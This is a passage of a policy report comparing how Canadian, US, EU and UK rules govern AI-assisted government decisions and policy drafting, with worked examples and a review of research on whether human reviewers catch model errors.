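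*The Empty Chair* (2025) tested software in a 19-person student assembly on making a campus more sustainable. The software transcribed the discussion live and generated comments that relevant people who were not in the room might have made. Participants and facilitators said the comments started new discussions and raised perspectives they had not considered, but that some were too general. They also worried about relying on AI to imagine other people's views. The software is probably safest as a reminder of whom to invite to the next meeting.

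### Who counts as an expert?

The reviewers in the Scottish evaluation were policy staff. People affected by the policy had written some of the replies, but they did not choose the themes. These people often know things that professionals don't. A planner who knows whether the zoning code permits a car park and what it would cost to staff can learn from somebody who lives in a van whether people would use it if it closed at seven in the morning, or if the guards asked for identification.

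Lived experience and professional expertise cannot replace each other. One van dweller's experience may be unusual, and consultation replies do not represent everyone in the respondents' position because people choose whether to respond. Professionals may have a better view of the whole city but be wrong about what people will accept. The homelessness benchmark found disagreement among experts, and involving affected people is therefore likely to increase it. That can be useful if it exposes a conflict before the council votes.

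*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for comparing policies meant to reduce harms from AI. Participants evaluate the policies, experts assess what they would cost to implement, and a language model estimates how much people would feel each policy reduced the harm. Evaluation by participants and cost assessment by experts would also suit the car-park decision, but using a model to estimate people's views is harder to justify when the city could ask vehicle dwellers directly.

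Affected people could also help before there are options to evaluate. A few vehicle dwellers could read the consultation question before it goes out and compare the long list of themes with the short one. Respondents could check whether the themes attached to their own replies match what they meant. They can judge this better than any reviewer, and checks by a hundred of them would be a useful test of Consult that doesn't depend on officials correcting its labels.

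The Institute for Government points out that junior officials have traditionally built professional expertise by gathering and synthesising evidence, work that models now do quickly. So that juniors can still develop this expertise, it suggests reserving some of these tasks for them, at least at first, while testing alternatives such as apprenticeships under senior officials or early jobs in frontline services.

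### Signing off

Analysis may reduce 57 themes to nine, and the briefing that a senior official signs may mention only three of those. The official can reject the recommendation or ask for more work, but cannot easily see what was left out. Turobov and Coyle therefore want each department's accountable officer to approve the workflow as well as the briefing, including the workflow's trade-offs and a rule on whether documents may leave the building. They recommend the assisted workflow as the default, in which the model does the first coding and analysts develop the themes.

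*Consult*, the tool's official transparency record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, correctly states that the tool does not make policy decisions. It also states that teams can use the tool's results to start drafting their report sooner. An official who signs that report should be able to see the long and short lists of themes side by side, along with the criteria for merging themes.

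## What do Canada and the United States require of automated decision support?

Canada and the United States both have binding instructions for federal agencies that use software to help decide individual cases. Having a human in the loop does not exempt an agency from these instructions in either country. Canada's instructions do not cover policy work. The American ones might cover some of it if officials rely heavily enough on a model, but each agency judges for itself whether its officials do.

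### What Canada's directive covers

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, asked for feedback on a new version in *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows the proposed wording beside the old. The final version numbers some subsections differently, so other details may have changed too.

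The directive covers a system that meets five conditions, which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains:

- A federal department uses it. About 97 institutions count as departments, but the tax agency does not.
- The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
- It is in production, meaning that it affects real people or businesses. A pilot counts if its outputs contribute to real decisions.
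- It replaces or assists human judgement.
- It plays a part in an administrative decision, which is one that could affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests.

In practice, the last condition limits the directive to individual decisions. But the directive covers even software that only gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of an applicant's file, "including cases where there is a human in the loop".

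### What each impact level requires

Before using a system, a department has to complete an impact assessment, a structured review of how the system could affect people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The department fills it in at the start of the design phase and again before launch, then publishes the final results. The score puts the system at one of four levels, and the duties grow with the level. The table follows the text proposed in the fourth review.

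| Duty | Level I (0–25%) | Level II (26–50%) | Level III (51–75%) | Level IV (76–100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Explanation | A general one, published online | Also an individual one with any refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Role of the human | Checks quality and can override the system | As Level I | Makes the final decision | As Level III |
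| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Some duties apply at every level. The department must tell people in advance that software will make or assist the decision, and must tell them how to challenge it. It must test the data and the model for bias before launch, and record complaints and each time staff overrode the system. If a company owns the software, the government must keep the right to access and test it.

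The individual explanation is probably the most useful of these protections. If a department refuses someone a benefit, it has to explain the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used that output. The applicant could then point out any factor that was wrong.

A person who makes the final decision may not have reviewed every part of the case. Canada's immigration department (IRCC) uses tools that can find an applicant eligible for a work permit extension, according to its *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs*. An officer then determines whether the applicant is still admissible to Canada and makes the final decision, but may not look at eligibility again. This is less worrying because officers can still approve applications that the tools did not, so a mistake by the tools is more likely to help an applicant than to hurt one.

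### A worked score

Suppose a department wants a language model to read housing benefit applications and recommend approval or refusal. The scores in this example are invented, but the maximums are official.

| Risk area | Maximum | Housing benefit system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 10 |
| Decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 55 | 28 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 90 |

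The raw score is 90/169, or 53%, which puts the system at Level III. A human must make the final decision on every application.

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, for measures such as audit trails, data checks and a process for appeals. A department that earns at least 80% of these points, which means 62 or more, gets 15% off its raw score. With fewer, it gets no deduction. The deduction would lower the housing benefit system's score to 90 × 0.85 = 76.5, which is 45% of 169 and puts it at Level II. The model could then refuse applications without a human deciding any of them.

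The deduction for mitigation points can move any system with a raw score from 87 to 99 to a level with weaker human involvement. It also lowers systems with raw scores from 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III, where one reviewer is enough and the deputy head can approve the system. Systems with raw scores from 44 to 49 drop from Level II to Level I, which removes the requirements for peer review and an individual explanation.

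The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also states that implementing the required measures does not change a project's level. This is compatible with the deduction if the statement refers to measures that a department takes because of the project's level. Those measures would count only when the department completes a new assessment.

The deduction is defensible because it gives departments an incentive to take precautions, and a system with tested data and a working appeals process is less dangerous than one without them. But appeals only help people who appeal, and someone without a fixed address may miss the deadline. Having a human decide every case protects those people too, if the review is careful.

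The points also give departments little reason to consult anyone. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77, so a department that earned none of those could still score 67, well above the threshold. However, the directive separately requires departments to involve their lawyers.

### Who checks the answers

Departments score their own systems. If they do not know an answer, the instructions tell them to select the lowest-scoring option. This could matter for commercial language models, because a department may know little about how the company trained them. Some questions reduce the problem by offering "unsure" as an answer. For example, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) includes this option for a question about bias in the training data and asks the department to explain why it is unsure.

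The main outside check is peer review. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers normally need at least five years of relevant experience and must disclose conflicts of interest. They start by checking the department's answers and confirming the impact level, then look at matters such as data quality, fairness and privacy. The department publishes the review, or a plain-language summary, before launching the system. The guide suggests allowing one to three months.

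A reviewer could therefore object if the housing benefit system's 62 mitigation points seemed too high. But Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that underestimates a system's risks enough to rate it Level I also avoids the reviewers most likely to notice the mistake.

Publishing the assessments gives outsiders some chance of noticing problems. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, counted 22 published assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department. Immigration lawyers told Kaye that they used the assessments to find out how software was sorting their clients. The department also, unusually, published a supporting analysis of a work-permit tool, which showed that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants.

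The official who oversaw the assessments acknowledged to Kaye that their quality varied. Earlier ones often came from IT departments, whose staff may know little about law or social effects. Twenty-two assessments is also few for about 97 institutions over five years, but it is unclear whether departments had few systems in scope or failed to assess some of them.

Some of the published measures would be useful in policy work. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a model that helps staff prioritise employment insurance claims describes how agents randomly check claims for which no change in benefit is expected. Such checks are a way to find what the model missed, as is reading a random sample of consultation replies.

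### Why policy work falls outside

The Government of Canada's scope guide suggests that departments consider "voluntary compliance" for systems outside the directive, such as those "supporting policy decisions". The activities it lists as out of scope include research, programme evaluation, brainstorming and drafting documents, as long as they do not affect the legal rights, privileges or interests of individuals or employees.

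The same software can therefore be in or out of scope depending on the material it processes. The directive applies when a model summarises one person's application for a housing benefit, but not when it summarises 5,000 consultation replies about who should qualify for the benefit, even though the second summary may affect far more people.

A model can also shape individual decisions when the directive doesn't apply. Suppose an analyst asks a model to help design the benefit, and it suggests requiring applicants to have been without a fixed address for at least 180 days. The minister puts this requirement in the regulations, and a simple program then rejects everyone with fewer than 180 days.

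The analyst's work is out of scope because it is policy drafting. The program is also out of scope, because it applies a clear legal criterion, such as the guide's example of a minimum age, without using judgement. The number from the model would determine the outcome of thousands of applications, but no department would have to assess how the model was used to choose it.

A full assessment every time an analyst brainstorms could take longer than the work itself, and a minister has to answer publicly for the policy. These are good reasons not to require one, but they support lighter duties better than no duties at all. Canada's separate guide on generative AI offers advice for such uses, without the directive's binding duties.

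### What voluntary compliance would involve

Much of the questionnaire would not fit the work of a policy team that volunteered to complete it. One question in the Government of Canada's 2025 wording asks whether the system will make an administrative decision or contribute to one, with no option for a policy. Others ask what proportion of clients the system will cover and whether it uses their personal information.

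The score could also be misleadingly low. Data is the largest risk area, with 55 of the 169 points, and a model that reads only published reports might get very few of them. If it scored zero there and got half the points in every other area, its total would be 57, or 34%. That is Level II ("moderate impact"), even if the policy would affect everyone in the country.

Some of the questions in the questionnaire would still be worth answering, including whether the effects of a decision are reversible, how long they could last, which groups would suffer most, and whether the department considered doing the work without automation. A policy team could answer these in a page and send the answers to an outside reviewer, and it would lose little by ignoring the score.

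### The American test

The American instructions are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 to replace a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), as the memorandum is titled, sets stricter duties for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

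- a person's or organisation's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- their access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including classified information

As in Canada, a use can qualify whether or not a human oversees the decision. Unlike Canada's directive, the US test does not require the decision to be about a particular client, so a decision that affects the safety of every airline passenger could qualify, as could one that denies a loan.

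The memorandum also lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. They include medical diagnosis, risk assessments of people seeking to enter the country, and decisions on access to public housing. An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

The memorandum recognises that AI can cause harm when it "merely informs" a decision, but the stricter duties apply only when the AI's output is a principal basis for one. The memorandum's definitions do not include "principal basis", so agencies have to work out how much influence triggers those duties.

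### Seven practices and two ways around them

For high-impact uses, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the AI before deployment, in ways that reflect real conditions.
2. Complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not help develop the AI must review and an official must sign to accept the risk.
3. Monitor the AI for harmful effects and changes in performance.
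4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected individuals a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

None of these requires a human to make the final decision, which Canada requires at Levels III and IV. A person must oversee the system, and another may review the case on appeal. An appeal is also less useful if people do not know that an agency used AI. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, Langevin (2026) finds that the 2024 memorandum required plain-language public notice and certain opt-out rights, and that M-25-21 dropped both.

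An agency can waive some of the practices if its chief AI officer determines in writing that following them would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Langevin considers the standard more permissive than the Biden administration's.

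Pilots are exempt from the practices if they are small and short, the chief AI officer certifies them, and people can opt in or out where possible. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The memorandum does not specify how small or short a pilot has to be.

### What agencies have reported

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the practices, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. They also had to be ready to report to the budget office. The memorandum does not require them to publish this documentation, so the public record consists mainly of annual inventories of AI uses, summaries of waivers, and agencies' plans.

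Langevin compared four agencies' plans in March 2026, three weeks before the deadline:

| Agency | Waivers | Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security | Not disclosed | Written risk assessment for each waiver, reviewed every year |
| General Services Administration | Not disclosed | Requests go to the chief AI officer and a senior board |
| Department of Labor | None expected | Its own assessment form, with no separate waiver process |
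| Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency | None expected | Still being developed |

These plans cannot show whether the agencies met the deadline. An agency that wrote "none expected" about waivers might follow every practice, or it might have decided that few of its uses are high-impact. To know which, an outsider would need to see the uses that the agency considered and decided were not high-impact.

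Agencies' earlier compliance record gives some reason for doubt. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by key federal AI policies. Nearly half of agencies had not published their required inventories. The small court supervision agency also had no finished procedure weeks before the deadline, and a wrong risk assessment could seriously affect the people it supervises.

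### Could drafting a regulation count as high-impact?

The Department of Transportation's plan to write rules with Gemini is a good test of the American definition. A binding regulation clearly has a legal effect, and an aviation rule affects human health and safety. It is less clear whether the model's output is a principal basis for the rule.

Suppose a rule will set how often airlines must inspect a part. If engineers choose an interval of 500 flight hours and Gemini turns their decision into legal language, the basis for the rule is the engineers' judgement, even if the model wrote 90% of the words. If Gemini suggests 500 hours and an official accepts it after a quick look, the output is a principal basis on any ordinary reading. A case between these two is one where Gemini summarises thousands of accident reports and an engineer chooses 500 hours after reading only the summary. The summary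 should probably count as a principal basis too, because the engineer has little other evidence.

An agency could object that drafting regulations is not among the 15 presumed categories, although a rule on transporting hazardous chemicals comes close to one of them. It could also cite two exclusions in the memorandum. The exclusion for "regulatory actions" covers rules about how people outside government use AI, not rules that an agency writes with AI. The other excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors, from the definition of an "AI system". This probably does not exempt a model that drafts text inside a word processor, because the definition of high-impact AI refers to "AI", not to an "AI system".

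The best reading is therefore that some rule drafting is high-impact and some is not. An agency that concluded that none of it is would have little to explain, since it must justify a negative answer in writing only for the presumed categories. It would also have to classify the tool before anyone knew how officials would use it. A department could reasonably expect its engineers to choose the inspection interval themselves, then find that they had started accepting the model's number under pressure to produce a draft in 20 minutes.

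Agencies' answers would most naturally appear in the inventories, which list uses of AI but not the rules each use helped produce. A single entry for a drafting assistant could cover both routine emails and an aviation rule. An entry would be much more informative if the agency stated whether the assistant drafts binding rules, whether it may propose their content, and why the agency did or did not consider the use high-impact.

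If rule drafting did count, the agency would have to test the model on that task and have someone outside the development team review the assessment. Both steps would be useful for the inspection rule. The right to appeal would fit less well because a rule is not an individual decision. However, US rulemaking law separately lets the public comment on most proposed rules.

Whether Canada's directive applies depends on the kind of decision, so it would not cover the drafting in any of these cases, however much the official relied on the model. The American test depends on how much the output matters. This suits policy work better, but an agency can apply the test properly only if it knows what its officials did with the draft.

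## What do European Union and United Kingdom law require?

In the EU and the UK, people have legal rights when software decides something about them, and sometimes when it only helps an official decide. Adding a human reviewer does not take a benefits system off the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but in the UK, meaningful human involvement exempts a decision from the special rules on automated decisions. Neither EU nor UK law covers much of the work of writing the policy that those decisions apply.

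### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential services. Point 5(a) covers systems intended to help public authorities evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count housing benefits and social housing as essential, but not tax relief.

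Whether a use is on the list depends on the purpose that the provider (the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name) gives the system in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. A human reviewer does not change that purpose, so the European Commission concludes that human involvement does not affect whether a use is listed.

This test is hard to apply to general-purpose language models. If a provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the whole system as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests they are allowed. If the provider has properly excluded high-risk uses but a benefits office still uses the assistant to score claims, the office can legally become the provider and take on the provider's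 duties.

The guidelines are a draft from May 2026. The final version was expected by the end of that year, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Even the final version would not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The exemption for preparatory tasks

A system on the list is exempt from the high-risk duties if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or does a preparatory task for an assessment. A system that profiles people is never exempt. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or finances.

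The European Commission gives these examples for public benefits:

| What the system does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Flags suspicious claims for a person to investigate | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk |
| Answers factual questions, such as the claimant's age | Exempt |
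| Summarises medical reports | Exempt, if the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports |
| Translates applications | Exempt |
| Suggests which office should assess a claim | Not on the list |

The medical summaries are the most doubtful of these. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission says that labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" goes beyond a narrow procedural task because it involves a value judgement. Reducing 30 pages to one involves many such judgements. The provider claims the exemption but has little control over whether a busy case handler opens the originals.

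If a summarising tool feeds a scoring model and their joint output materially influences decisions, the Commission treats the two as one high-risk system. Providers therefore cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless on their own.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasoning before launch and register the exempted system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this registration duty, but the final amendments kept it, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). National authorities can use the database to choose which systems to check, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

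### What a public body has to do

Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a law. But people can be aware of the bias and still be subject to it, and the article does not generally require anyone to review each case. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people normally have to confirm each match before anyone acts on it.

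The public body that uses the system has its own duties, which Osborne Clarke sets out in their amended form. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. It must also check that any input data it controls is relevant and representative, monitor the system, suspend its use if it becomes dangerous, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must register its use of the system, may not use a system that the provider has not registered, and must tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them.

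Before first using the system, the public body must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment describes how, how often and for how long the body will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The body sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

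Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if an officer made the final decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

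### When the duties start

The duties for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which EUR-Lex lists as in force, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Systems put into service before 2 December 2027 are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A benefits agency that introduces a scoring model on 1 December 2027 could use it for 32 months before the high-risk duties apply, as long as it does not significantly redesign the model. An agency that introduces one on 3 December would have to comply immediately. This gives agencies some reason to rush systems into service before the cutoff, although the law is meant to encourage careful preparation.

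### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Until those dates, people in the EU must rely mainly on data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or where the person has explicitly consented. A benefits agency would normally need an authorising law.

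In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid the rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by having an officer approve whatever the software recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave only a general description and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

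The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also worried that, if the score counted only as preparation for a decision, the woman could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, or from the bank, which did not know how the score worked.

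If benefits officers refuse nearly everyone a model scores below 40 out of 100, the ruling suggests that the score is the real decision, even when an officer signs every letter. The case involved two separate companies, but its reasoning should apply at least as strongly when one agency both produces the score and acts on it.

The court did not define "strongly". How often officers agree with the model is useful evidence of how strongly they rely on it, but it is not conclusive, because careful officers would also usually agree with an accurate model.

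### The UK's replacement for Article 22

The UK kept its own copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026:

- Article 22A defines the decisions covered. They must have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and there must be no meaningful human involvement in taking them.
- Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive information, such as health data.
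- Article 22C requires four safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the decision, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.
- Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on some of these points, including what counts as meaningful human involvement.

The main change is that the UK now allows most fully automated significant decisions if the organisation provides the safeguards, whereas the EU forbids them unless an exception applies. The restrictions on sensitive data still matter for benefits, because a claim for sickness benefit contains health information. Without the claimant's explicit consent, an agency would generally need both a substantial public interest and a law that requires or authorises the automated decision.

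The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit, so it does not bind UK courts, although they may consider it. Much therefore depends on what counts as "meaningful".

The Data Protection Act has parallel rules for police and other law enforcement bodies. The relevant part, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), has the same test of human involvement but covers only decisions with an adverse effect.

### What makes human involvement meaningful?

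The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on this in March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
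- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

A human must review every decision before the organisation applies it to the person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the human was involved.

In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO considers this meaningful human involvement. It would not be meaningful if the warning had gone out automatically and the manager had looked at it only after a complaint.

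These criteria are demanding, but they do not explicitly include time for review, and neither does the AI Act's duty to assign competent people to oversight. A reviewer with 20 seconds per claim might have the training and authority to change any of them. The best argument that such a review fails the ICO's test is that nobody can take the relevant data into account that quickly, unless the claim is very simple.

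The guidance may still change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a draft under consultation, and the law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later in 2026. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is due to follow. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) explains that regulations that took effect in May 2026 require the ICO to prepare it.

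### Three models and one housing benefit

The housing benefit in the Canadian example requires claimants to have had no fixed address for at least 180 days. A government could use a language model to score each claim, summarise each claimant's file, or help write the eligibility policy.

| What the model does | EU AI Act | EU Article 22 | UK Articles 22A–22D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores a claim | High-risk | Applies if officers draw strongly on the score | Apply unless an officer is meaningfully involved |
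| Summarises the file | On the list but probably exempt | Probably does not apply if an officer decides | Probably do not apply if an officer decides |
| Drafts the policy | Not on the list | Does not apply | Do not apply |

#### Scoring the claim

Once the AI Act's duties start, EU claimants whose claims are scored by a model will have a right to know about the model and to get an explanation if a refusal harms them. These rights will apply whether or not an officer reviewed the score carefully.

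In the UK, the new articles give the claimant all four safeguards if that review was a formality and none if it was meaningful, although any ordinary right to appeal against a benefit decision remains. This has some logic, since a careful officer also protects the claimant, but it gives departments a reason to describe their reviews as meaningful. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence of inconsistent practice. A claimant cannot easily tell from a refusal letter how carefully an officer reviewed the score.

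#### Summarising the file

Suppose the file contains a shelter's letter showing that the claimant has been homeless for 200 days. The model leaves the letter out of its summary, and the officer refuses the claim.

In the EU, the provider would probably have registered the summariser as exempt, so the claimant would have no right under the AI Act to be told about it. Under EU and UK data protection rules, the officer made the decision. The ICO expects officers to take the relevant data into account, and an officer who read only the summary arguably did not. But the ICO's criteria matter only if the system made a decision, and a summary that does not evaluate the claim is probably not a decision. The SCHUFA ruling might help an EU claimant if officers relied only on the summary, but a court would have to extend the ruling from scores to summaries.

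The claimant could still appeal in the ordinary way and resubmit the letter, but they might never learn why the officer missed it the first time. Canada's directive, by contrast, covers software that summarises an applicant's file for an officer.

The system could become high-risk if the model added a sentence such as "the claimant probably does not meet the 180-day requirement", because the European Commission treats a specific evaluation of a case as more than preparatory.

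#### Drafting the policy

A model that proposed the 180-day requirement would not have evaluated any individual claimant. The European Commission's closest example is a system for designing life insurance products. The Commission's webpage on the high-risk list, *Essential Services*, says that such a system falls outside the list because it does not assess any individual's risk, even though the design may determine which products are available and how an insurer prices them. A model that designs a benefit would be outside the list for the same reason.

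The data protection rules do not help either, because a general eligibility rule is not a decision about a particular person. If the model processed consultation replies that contained personal data, the government would have to protect that data, but that duty would not give anyone a right to challenge the rule.

The simple program that refuses anyone with fewer than 180 days is probably not an "AI system" under the AI Act, which does not cover all software. Article 22 of the GDPR probably applies to the program's refusals, because that article covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI.

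The UK position is less clear. The ICO says that software does not make its own decision when it merely applies a simple rule that a human has set, and gives the example of a business that chooses which payment cards to accept. If the same reasoning applied to the benefit, refused claimants would not get the four safeguards. But the ICO also lists refusing a benefit as a decision with legal effect, so it might not apply that reasoning here.

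It is also somewhat misleading to treat the rule as a human's, because a model suggested the number. Even a claimant with every right in the table could dispute only how long they had been homeless, such as whether it was 179 days or 181.

### Where the law touches policy work

Neither data protection law nor the AI Act covers policymaking itself, because both focus on individuals. Data protection law concerns information and decisions about identifiable people, and point 5(a) of the AI Act's list concerns the eligibility of particular people. A few provisions of the AI Act do, however, come close to covering policy work.

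The most relevant provision is Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that AI produced it. This seems to include a government's consultation paper. But according to Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, the duty does not apply if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Nearly every government publication meets these conditions, at least formally. Having a human in the loop therefore exempts governments from the one disclosure duty that might have required them to tell the public about a model's role in a policy paper.

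The high-risk list also has a part on elections and referendums. The European Commission would treat a chatbot as high-risk if political campaigners used it to persuade voters to support a policy. A model that wrote the policy would not be on the list, even if it affected people's lives more.

Policy teams may also use a high-risk system by accident. If a provider sells a general assistant for every government task without excluding the listed high-risk uses, the whole system could count as high-risk. A department that used it only for drafting policy would then have to keep its logs for at least six months and assess its effects on fundamental rights. A provider could prevent this by clearly excluding those uses, so these duties are not a reliable protection.

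The Commission could deal with the gap more directly. It must review the high-risk list every year, and it can add uses in the eight existing areas without a new law if they are at least as risky as those already listed. Designing the rules for a housing benefit arguably falls under access to essential public services. The criteria for additions include how many people a system could harm, whether they can opt out, how vulnerable they are, and how easily the outcome could be reversed. A badly chosen eligibility rule could raise concerns under all four. However, the Commission must also consider how far a human can override the system and what remedies already exist, both of which would weaken the case for adding this use.

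If the Commission added policy drafting to the list, the right to an explanation would still not apply, because it covers only decisions about a particular person. The fundamental rights assessment would suit policy drafting much better, because a policy team could say which groups a rule is likely to affect and how it might harm them. The team would have to do this before first using the model.

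## Does human review catch a model's mistakes?

Much of the law and guidance described so far relies on a person noticing when a model is wrong. In experiments, people notice some mistakes but accept many others, including ones they would have avoided working alone. A mostly accurate model can still improve their work overall. An agency may therefore have good reason to give its staff a model even if it has little reason to expect them to catch the model's errors.

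### Green's case against human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts that call for human oversight of government software. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes on its own, 14 emphasise officials' discretion to overrule it, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

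An agency can get around a restriction on fully automated decisions by having someone approve each decision without reviewing it. Allowing officials to overrule the software helps only if they do so at the right times, and often they don't. American judges, for example, have frequently rejected a risk score's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which kept more people in jail. For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer is supposed to understand the system and consider everything else that is relevant. But Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong outputs more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to check.

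Green also objects that a requirement for human review makes a bad system easier to adopt, and moves the blame to a junior employee when it fails. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In policy work, if an invented figure reached a minister, the analyst who missed it would probably be blamed, rather than the manager who had allowed 20 minutes for the draft.

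In one of Green's examples, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing, but upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any decisions. Guidance for policy officials that lets a model inform a policy but not determine it has much the same problem, unless it explains how much influence is acceptable.

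Having better reviewers would not resolve the objection about legitimacy, because a police force with excellent reviewers could more easily defend a system it should not have. Whether people can catch errors, however, is a factual question. Green's evidence on it predates today's language models and mostly concerns software that makes predictions about individual people.

### Risk scores in 2019

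Some of that evidence comes from Green's own experiments. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that each defendant would miss their trial or be arrested again if released. One group also saw a statistical model's estimate. The researchers knew what had happened to the defendants, so they could score every estimate.

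An answer earned 1 − (estimate − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% for someone who kept to the terms earned 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. A false positive is a defendant who kept to the terms but whose estimate was above the 50% threshold.

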